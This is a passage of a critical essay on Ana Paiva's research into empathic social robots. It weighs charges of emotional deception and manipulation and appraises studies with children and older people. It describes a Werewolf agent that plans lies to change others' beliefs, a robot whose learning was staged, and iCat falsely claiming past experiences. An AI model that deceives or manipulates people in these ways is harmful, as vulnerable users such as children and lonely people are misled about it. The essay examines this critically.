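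Danaher also quotes Damiano and Dumouchel, who argue that emotional cues in robots trigger immediate reactions and that using them "does not require any false beliefs". This fits the people who grow fond of their vacuum cleaners. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, similarly compares such technology to stage magic, where the audience helps to create the illusion. Sharkey and Sharkey accept this for audiences who know something about robots but think it less likely for young children or people with cognitive impairments. That seems right. The same sad face can deceive one person in a care home and merely amuse another, so we can't tell whether a robot deceives people just by inspecting it.

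Damiano and Dumouchel's reply, if it works as a defence against the charge of deception, also supports the charge of manipulation. If the robot's sadness moves people without depending on what they believe, it may not deceive them, but correcting their beliefs won't free them from its influence.

The public seems divided about deception by robots. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a survey covering Danaher's types of deception. About half of the respondents asked about the superficial kind called it unjustifiable. Most people rejected the hidden kind, for which the example was a housecleaning robot that secretly filmed. Respondents tended to blame the developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

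### Whose feelings is the robot showing?

Hidden aims are a more serious problem for Paiva than sad faces. Danaher compares a robot to Christian in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who courts Roxane with letters that she doesn't know Cyrano wrote. Danaher suggests asking whose motives any robot's signals serve. If a companion robot looks worried about you because its maker wants you to buy vitamins, knowing that it is a machine won't help you much unless you also know what its maker wants.

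Paiva and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in their chapter, calling faked signals, such as a cheat's smile, the biggest danger of signalling. They cite a model in which cooperation can still spread when there are many possible signals, presumably because cooperators can switch to one that the cheats haven't copied yet. They also hope that software will get better at judging whether an expression is trustworthy. But they are thinking mainly of agents that set out to cheat, and a well-meaning robot's smile is no better as evidence of good intentions, since it too can be produced with a line of code.

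### Agents built to lie

Paiva has also helped to build agents that lie for a harmless reason. *The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013), which she co-wrote with three others, describes characters created for MIXER, a game for children aged 9 to 11 about conflict between groups. The player acts as an invisible friend to a character who meets children playing by different rules. The game teaches that playing by different rules is not the same as cheating.

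The five characters play a version of Werewolf in which one of them is secretly the werewolf. In each round they all accuse somebody and expel the agreed suspect. The werewolf wins if it lasts until only one victim is left, so it has to lie. The researchers compared two versions of the werewolf. The simpler one could represent what the others believed, and it tried to make one victim suspect another. The more advanced one could also represent what the victims thought it believed. To avoid attention, it accused whoever was already under suspicion, so that it seemed to be reasoning as the victims did.

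The simpler werewolf won none of its ten games, and the advanced one won two of its ten. Sixty people recruited online then watched a video of one of the two versions, and those who saw the advanced werewolf rated it more intelligent and better at deceiving. The ratings are weak evidence because each group saw only the best game for its version, and the advanced werewolf won its game while the simpler one was caught.

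Nobody should object to a werewolf lying in a game of Werewolf, but the way the agent lies matters for real robots. Its goal is to change what someone else thinks, such as making one player suspect another, and its planner looks for actions that will do this. Here the targets were other characters in the game, and the beliefs were false. But a designer could write goals such as "the child believes the game was close" or "the customer believes the offer ends tonight" in much the same form. The authors also named the deceptive display of emotion as an interesting extension.

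### Paiva's own position

A direct answer from Paiva to the charge of emotional deception is hard to find. *The Great Deceivers* comes closest, but it doesn't help her much. It lists "the exchange of non-existent emotions" among the ways people deceive each other in everyday life. It also says that a successful character leads people to feel that it has an inner life and is in some sense alive. The characters it discusses are on a screen, where this is ordinary fiction. A robot that showed sadness in someone's kitchen would be doing much the same thing, without a game or a story to make clear that it was fiction.

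Her latest statement on the subject comes from a debate on *Sociedade Civil*, a programme on the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP. According to the paraphrase in INESC-ID's *In the Media* (2026), she was asked whether AI was close to consciousness and replied that current systems still lack crucial abilities, including social and empathic qualities. Since her own robots display empathy, she may have meant that current systems don't have empathy, even if they can display it. The 2021 chapter counts an agent's response as empathic whatever mechanism produces it.

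On that reading, however, the machines display a quality they lack, so Sharkey and Sharkey's charge applies whenever someone takes the display at face value. Paiva would then find it difficult to use Danaher's defence, because it counts sufficiently rich behaviour as the quality itself. She may have meant only that the behaviour isn't rich enough yet, which would fit his view, but the paraphrase is too short to tell.

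She could still defend the robots by pointing to their effects, as Sharkey and Sharkey do with robot pets. She would then need to show that the people who respond to the display are better off, and that those most likely to misunderstand it are not harmed.

### What should the law do?

In the same debate, according to INESC-ID, Paiva said that people tend to trust machines that appear rational. She called for legislation that keeps pace with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to avoid problems of transparency and manipulation. Her call goes further than the 2021 safeguards, which mostly relied on designers and ethics boards to behave well. INESC-ID's paraphrase doesn't link it to the EU's AI Act or any other particular law.

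Sharkey and Sharkey would make manufacturers prove that a robot causes no psychological harm, much as drug companies have to produce evidence for a medicine. For sensitive uses, such as the care of babies, young children and vulnerable older people, they would ban robots by default until the maker had shown convincing benefits. They also suggest a law to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them, for example into buying advertised goods. And they want someone to check promotional claims, such as the claim that a toy robot called Cozmo has "real emotions".

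These proposals deal with the weakness in Paiva's earlier safeguards, since a dishonest maker could no longer remove the limits. They also answer the question of who is liable when AI does damage, which the RTP panel discussed, according to *AI ethics with Ana Paiva*, a notice from her university department, DEI. Sharkey and Sharkey don't think a robot can be responsible for deceiving anyone. They hold its developers and sellers partly responsible if they should have foreseen the harm, even if they didn't intend it.

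A rule that put the burden of proof on makers would affect Paiva's own field as well as the companies she worries about. A prosocial robot for a primary school or a care home would be among the sensitive uses. To get it approved, its makers would need evidence of how it affects children and older people over months of use, however good their intentions.

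## What do the studies with children and lonely people show?

In her 2022 Vienna talk, Paiva described a robot that wrote badly so that children could correct it. The hope was that this would improve the children's own handwriting, since a teacher has to look closely at a pupil's mistakes. Chandra, Paradeda and four colleagues, including Paiva, tested this in *Do Children Perceive Whether a Robotic Peer is Learning or Not?* (2018) with 25 children aged seven to nine at a private school in Porto Salvo, Portugal. AIhub's summary of her talk gives the number of children as 24.

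### Teaching a robot to write

Each child had four sessions over about a month with Michael, a Nao humanoid robot. Michael greeted the child, said it had trouble writing and showed its poor grades. It then wrote 16 letters on a touchscreen, one at a time. The child corrected the shape of each letter with a slider and wrote a proper version beside it. At the end, the robot thanked the child and said it would practise before they next met.

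For 13 of the children, the robot's letters got better from session to session, and its grades rose from 2 to 5 out of 5. For the other 12, its writing stayed bad and its grade stayed at 2.

To measure learning, the researchers had the children pick out the best-shaped version of each of nine letters and write each letter, before and after teaching. The median score of those with the improving robot rose from 6.7 to 7.2, with ten children doing better and three staying the same. They gained significantly more than the other group (p = 0.035). The paper reports that all 12 children in the other group improved, but not significantly. Those two statements can't both be right, because 12 improvements out of 12 would be very strong evidence on the statistical test the researchers used (p = 0.0005).

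Chandra and colleagues suggest that children tried harder when they saw that their teaching was working. A simpler explanation is that these children saw better letters in the later sessions. No group practised without a robot, so the experiment can't show that a robot works better than a worksheet. In *Children Teach Handwriting to a Social Robot with Different Learning Competencies*, Chandra, Dillenbourg and Paiva (2020) added a study in which the robot improved steadily, improved in a personalised way or didn't improve. They again concluded that children learnt with a robot that was learning.

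All 13 children whose robot improved rated how much they liked it at 4 or 5 out of 5, as did 11 of the 12 whose robot never improved. In her talk, Paiva presented this as a finding that poor writing didn't reduce the children's fondness for the robot. But a questionnaire can't detect much of a difference when nearly everyone gives high marks.

### Was the robot deceiving the children?

Michael's struggle was almost entirely staged. Chandra, Dillenbourg and Paiva had drawn up a taxonomy of children's handwriting errors for use with a robot of this kind. In the experiment, the robot appeared to make three common errors: parts of a letter out of proportion, gaps in a stroke and tilted letters. Software drew the letters on the screen while the Nao moved its arm in time to mime writing them. According to AIhub, the team had trained a robotic arm to draw characters, but it was too big and dangerous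 for a classroom. The researchers also made up the grades and the teacher who supposedly gave them.

Most of this looks harmless. Adults pretend not to know how to spell a word so that a child can tell them, and few people would call that lying. The pretence is meant to help the child, and many children probably partly see through it.

The robot's progress is harder to defend. It improved at a constant rate, however well or badly a child taught it. The children with the other robot couldn't have helped it whatever they did. Yet 9 of those 12 gave high scores when asked whether its handwriting was improving, although they knew its grades hadn't changed, and 11 rated themselves good teachers. They may just have been kind about a struggling pupil. The researchers also kept up the pretence that the robot was learning from them, telling the children before the interviews that honest answers were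 important for its learning.

If the children believed it, this was deception by Sharkey and Sharkey's standard. Four sessions of about 15 minutes probably did little harm, and the children with the improving robot did get better at writing. But the deception was largely avoidable. The researchers could have explained the trick at the end, though their published procedure ends with the interview and includes no such explanation. Better still, they could have made the robot's progress depend on the child's corrections, so that "I taught it to write" would have been true. The deception would matter more in a product that a child used all year, because she might judge her own abilities by progress that a programmer had fixed in advance.

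### Feeling supported and learning something

In *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (2014), Leite, Castellano, Paiva and colleagues had 16 eight- and nine-year-olds play chess once a week for five weeks against iCat, a cat-like robot made by Philips. The robot estimated from a child's face and the state of the game whether the child was feeling good or bad. If the child seemed to be feeling bad, it might offer praise, encouragement or advice, or deliberately play a bad move. The children mostly didn't recognise the bad moves as help. One complained, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!"

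The children rated the robot's company, helpfulness and ability to hold their interest about the same in week five as in week one. In an earlier study, when the robot had no empathic model, some of these ratings had fallen. The stable ratings are encouraging because children often lose interest in robots once the novelty wears off. But every child in the new study played with the empathic version, so the comparison is between two separate studies. With 16 children, a moderate decline would also be easy to miss. The reported measures don't include whether the children improved at chess.

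The children felt well supported. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave "iCat cares about me" an average of 2.75, and all 16 gave the top score to "iCat accepts me for who I am". On the same items, a sample of 416 American children, aged about 13 on average, had given their own peers 2.27 and 2.47. Leite and colleagues conclude that the robot seemed about as supportive as a peer, though they warn that children like to please adults. Their conclusion is generous, because the children saw the robot for only 20 minutes a week and it had far fewer chances to disappoint them than a friend would.

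When the children ranked the kinds of support, praise came first and practical help, such as the robot's bad moves, last. A company that wanted children to like its robot would therefore have a reason to design it to flatter them. Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) had already warned that badly chosen empathic behaviour could backfire.

In one of its comforting lines, iCat told the child that it understood how they felt because "I've been through similar situations". This is a plainer deception than a sad face, because it is a false statement about the robot's past. Leite and colleagues ask whether children should be told in advance that the robot's concern isn't real, but leave the question open. Children should be told, at least when the robot makes claims like that one. The robot could easily say "That was a hard position" instead.

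*Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues, 2019), also co-written by Paiva, did measure learning. In the study, 63 pupils with an average age of nearly 14 played a game about building a sustainable city. Some played in pairs with an empathic Nao robot, some in pairs with a less responsive version, and some in threes with no robot. The empathic robot tracked whoever was speaking, matched its voice to theirs and responded to the mood of the group, but it couldn't understand what the pupils said.

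It made no difference to what the pupils knew. On a 12-question factual test, all three groups started at about 9.3 and fell to between 7.9 and 8.4 after a single session. The robot probably didn't cause the drop, because the scores of pupils without a robot fell too. The pupils may have been tired, or the second test may have been harder for them, although the two versions had proved equally difficult in a pilot with 48 other children.

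The positive result came from the pupils' remarks, which the researchers sorted into comments on the score, in-depth discussion, and "meaningful conversations", in which someone objected to a move or took a stand on sustainability. Meaningful conversations made up 25% of the coded remarks with the empathic robot, 18% with no robot and 12% with the less responsive robot. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the empathic robot fostered meaningful discussion.

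The evidence for this is thin. Their overall test gives p = 0.052, which they report as 0.05, and it treats remarks from the same conversation as independent. The published percentages and test result fit counts of 39 meaningful exchanges in 11 sessions with the empathic robot (3.5 per session), 22 in seven sessions without a robot (3.1) and 14 in ten sessions with the less responsive robot (1.4). The groups without a robot had an extra child, which makes them harder to compare with the others. The clearest difference is the low rate with the less responsive robot, so an unresponsive robot may be worse than no robot at all.

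The researchers then brought the empathic robot back to the school for four sessions over two months with another group of pupils, 18 of whom they included in the analysis. Factual scores fell from 9.0 to 6.9 after the first session and were 7.3 at the end. Yet nearly all the pupils indicated that the robot had become more helpful over time. By the last session, they were upgrading more buildings and skipping more turns to let the upgrades take effect. This may show more careful thinking about sustainability, as the researchers suggest, or just more practice at the game.

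Alves-Oliveira and colleagues were also more open with their pupils than the handwriting researchers. They explained how the robot worked and when it would leave, much as a school might introduce a temporary teacher. They made clear that it wouldn't grade anyone.

### Advice for a bullied character

The FearNot! project comes closest to testing whether an artificial character can change how children get on with each other outside the session. A child watches a virtual pupil being bullied and then types in advice. The character may try the advice or refuse because it doesn't feel strong enough to stand up to the bully. The child then sees what happens. The researchers based the chances of success on studies of real bullying.

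Sapouna, Wolke and colleagues (2010), in *Virtual Learning Intervention to Reduce Bullying Victimization in Primary School*, ran a controlled trial with 1,129 children in 27 British and German schools. Paiva was one of 12 authors. Some classes used the FearNot! software for half an hour a week over three weeks, while the others had normal lessons. Among children who were bullied at the start, FearNot! users were 41% more likely than the other children to have stopped being bullied one week after the programme ended. The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 81%.

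One week after the programme, 20.8% of the FearNot! children and 27.4% of the others were victims of bullying, but the difference was no longer significant at four weeks. When the researchers analysed the countries separately, they found a significant benefit for bullied children only in the UK. They also gave the software to the classes with up-to-date computers instead of assigning classes at random, and schools that can afford better computers may differ in other ways. All the figures depend on children's own reports, and a programme about bullying might change what they report as well as what happens to them.

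*FearNot!* (2011), a later paper from the project, found that the software helped bystanders become defenders of victims in Germany, but not in the UK. The benefit to bullied children, by contrast, appeared in the UK. Differences between schools in the two countries may explain this, but such a patchy pattern could also arise by chance.

Paiva's later work on cyberbullying mainly targets bystanders. She told Dinheiro Vivo (translated from Portuguese) that the project was "to train what we call bystanders", and that AI would help victims by "motivating others to report and help". She gave no results in the interview. Still, the design suits her argument better than most of her robots do, because it is meant to benefit a child other than the one being trained. Researchers could also check without a questionnaire whether witnesses report abuse or send the victim a message.

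Some evidence suggests that a robot can have this kind of effect face to face. Chandra, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Can a Child Feel Responsible for Another*, had 40 children aged six to eight work in pairs, with one child teaching the other to write while either a robot or an adult supervised. According to Alves-Oliveira and colleagues' later summary, the children felt more responsible and gave each other more corrections when the robot supervised. Perhaps they left less of the teaching to the robot than they would have to an adult. If so, a less capable helper may sometimes be better at getting children to help each other.

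### What worries teachers

Paiva also co-wrote a 2017 study, led by Sofia Serholt, of teachers' ethical concerns about classroom robots. The main concerns included privacy, responsibility and children's dependence on the robots.

An empathic robot makes the privacy problem worse. The robot in the sustainability lessons needed a microphone on each pupil, and it kept records of their performance so that it could refer to earlier sessions. Such records might help a teacher spot a child who is falling behind, but the school, and perhaps the manufacturer, would also learn from them who gets upset easily. Parents signed consent forms for the experiment, but a pupil could hardly avoid a robot the school had made part of ordinary lessons.

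Responsibility is awkward because the teacher has to answer for a robot whose decisions she may not be able to explain. If it praises the wrong child after a quarrel, she will have to sort it out. As for dependence, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues cite Serholt's study on the risks of attachment, deception and robot authority. They responded by telling pupils about the robot's limits and when it would leave. That suits a two-month visit, but a school that bought the robot couldn't give pupils a leaving date.

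Paiva discussed similar questions about chatbots with Goreti Marreiros, president of the Portuguese AI association APPIA, on *A Próxima Vaga*, a podcast from the newspaper Expresso. The episode's title was a question about whether chatbots would make students lazier and less critical. INESC-ID's short notice mentions equal access to education and human interaction as essential to learning, but it doesn't separate Paiva's views from Marreiros's. The concern for human interaction fits Paiva's other work. The handwriting study suggests that one way to use a chatbot without making students lazy is to have it make mistakes for them to find and explain. The students should know that the mistakes are deliberate.

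### Robots for lonely people

Paiva made her boldest claim about companionship on another Expresso podcast, *O Futuro do Futuro*. She is sure robots can soon become "a catalyst for humanity" by keeping lonely people company, according to *Professor Ana Paiva takes part in the "Expresso" newspaper podcast*, an undated notice from her department, DEI Técnico. The notice doesn't include her reasons.

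A catalyst makes other substances react with each other, so the phrase suggests a robot that brings people together. This would fit the 2021 handbook chapter, in which Paiva and colleagues wanted agents to evoke kindness towards other humans as well as towards the agent. But she told Dinheiro Vivo that an EU-funded project on companions for older people and children aimed to create a relationship between human and machine and to understand how that can happen. A robot could achieve that without changing its owner's relationships with other people.

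van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, looked for signs of deception and attachment among older people. Their analysis covered 14 residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90. Each had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which a Pepper robot told them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. An experimenter, out of sight, cued its lines. Ten of the residents had four sessions with a version that showed emotion through its voice and movements and four with a neutral version. The other four residents met only the neutral version.

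Most residents became only slightly or moderately attached, and attachment didn't grow over time. Two were already highly attached when the researchers first measured it, after the fourth session, and they stayed that way. Both were in the group that met the emotional robot, but so were most of the participants. In the final interviews, three people, including the two highly attached residents, called the robot deceptive. All three considered the deception acceptable because a more machine-like robot would have been unpleasant. The researchers had explained emotional deception before these interviews, so the answers don't show what the residents had believed during the sessions. They do suggest that some people can recognise the pretence and still be fond of the robot.

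These results are mildly reassuring about healthy older people, but they provide little evidence for or against Paiva's claim. Thirteen of the 14 participants were married or in a relationship and said they weren't lonely. Hearing a few minutes of facts about the Statue of Zeus is also very different from daily companionship. Van Maris and colleagues suspect that lonely people may become attached more easily. They didn't measure whether the robot changed how much time participants spent with other people, so we can't tell whether it acted as a catalyst.

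### Leading people back to others

Suppose Rosa, a widow of 79, gets a companion robot, and after three months she scores much lower on a loneliness questionnaire. She may be talking to the robot for three hours a day. Or the robot may have learned that she used to play cards, told her about the Thursday game at the community centre and reminded her to go. Her score wouldn't show which had happened, and the robot's usage figures would look better in the first case.

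To tell them apart, researchers would have to count her visits, phone calls and outings with other people before the robot arrives and while she has it, and record how many she started herself. They should also ask whether her family visit less often, as Sharkey and Sharkey fear. A comparison group could get a weekly human visitor, or a phone call about local activities, because a cheaper option might work just as well as the robot.

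The most informative test would be to take the robot away for a month. If Rosa still goes to the card game, the robot has helped her reconnect with other people. If she is as lonely as before, or lonelier, it was a substitute for them. Van Maris and colleagues questioned their residents again after the last robot session, but only about the robot and a short time later.

The robot's design would also give some clues about whether it leads people back to others. iCat told children "I really enjoy playing with you!", which strengthens the tie to the robot. It could have suggested a game against a classmate. A robot meant to lead people back to others should make such suggestions often, and its makers should be pleased when people use it less, but charging a monthly subscription gives them a reason to want people to keep using it.

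Some people have nobody to go back to, or are too ill to leave the house. A robot that only keeps them company may be much better for them than silence, and it would be cruel to withhold it because it hadn't improved their social life. But care homes and families could easily start to describe people as having nobody, or as too ill, when the difficulty is finding someone to visit them. Someone should ask Rosa whom she would like to see before deciding that a robot is the best company she can have.
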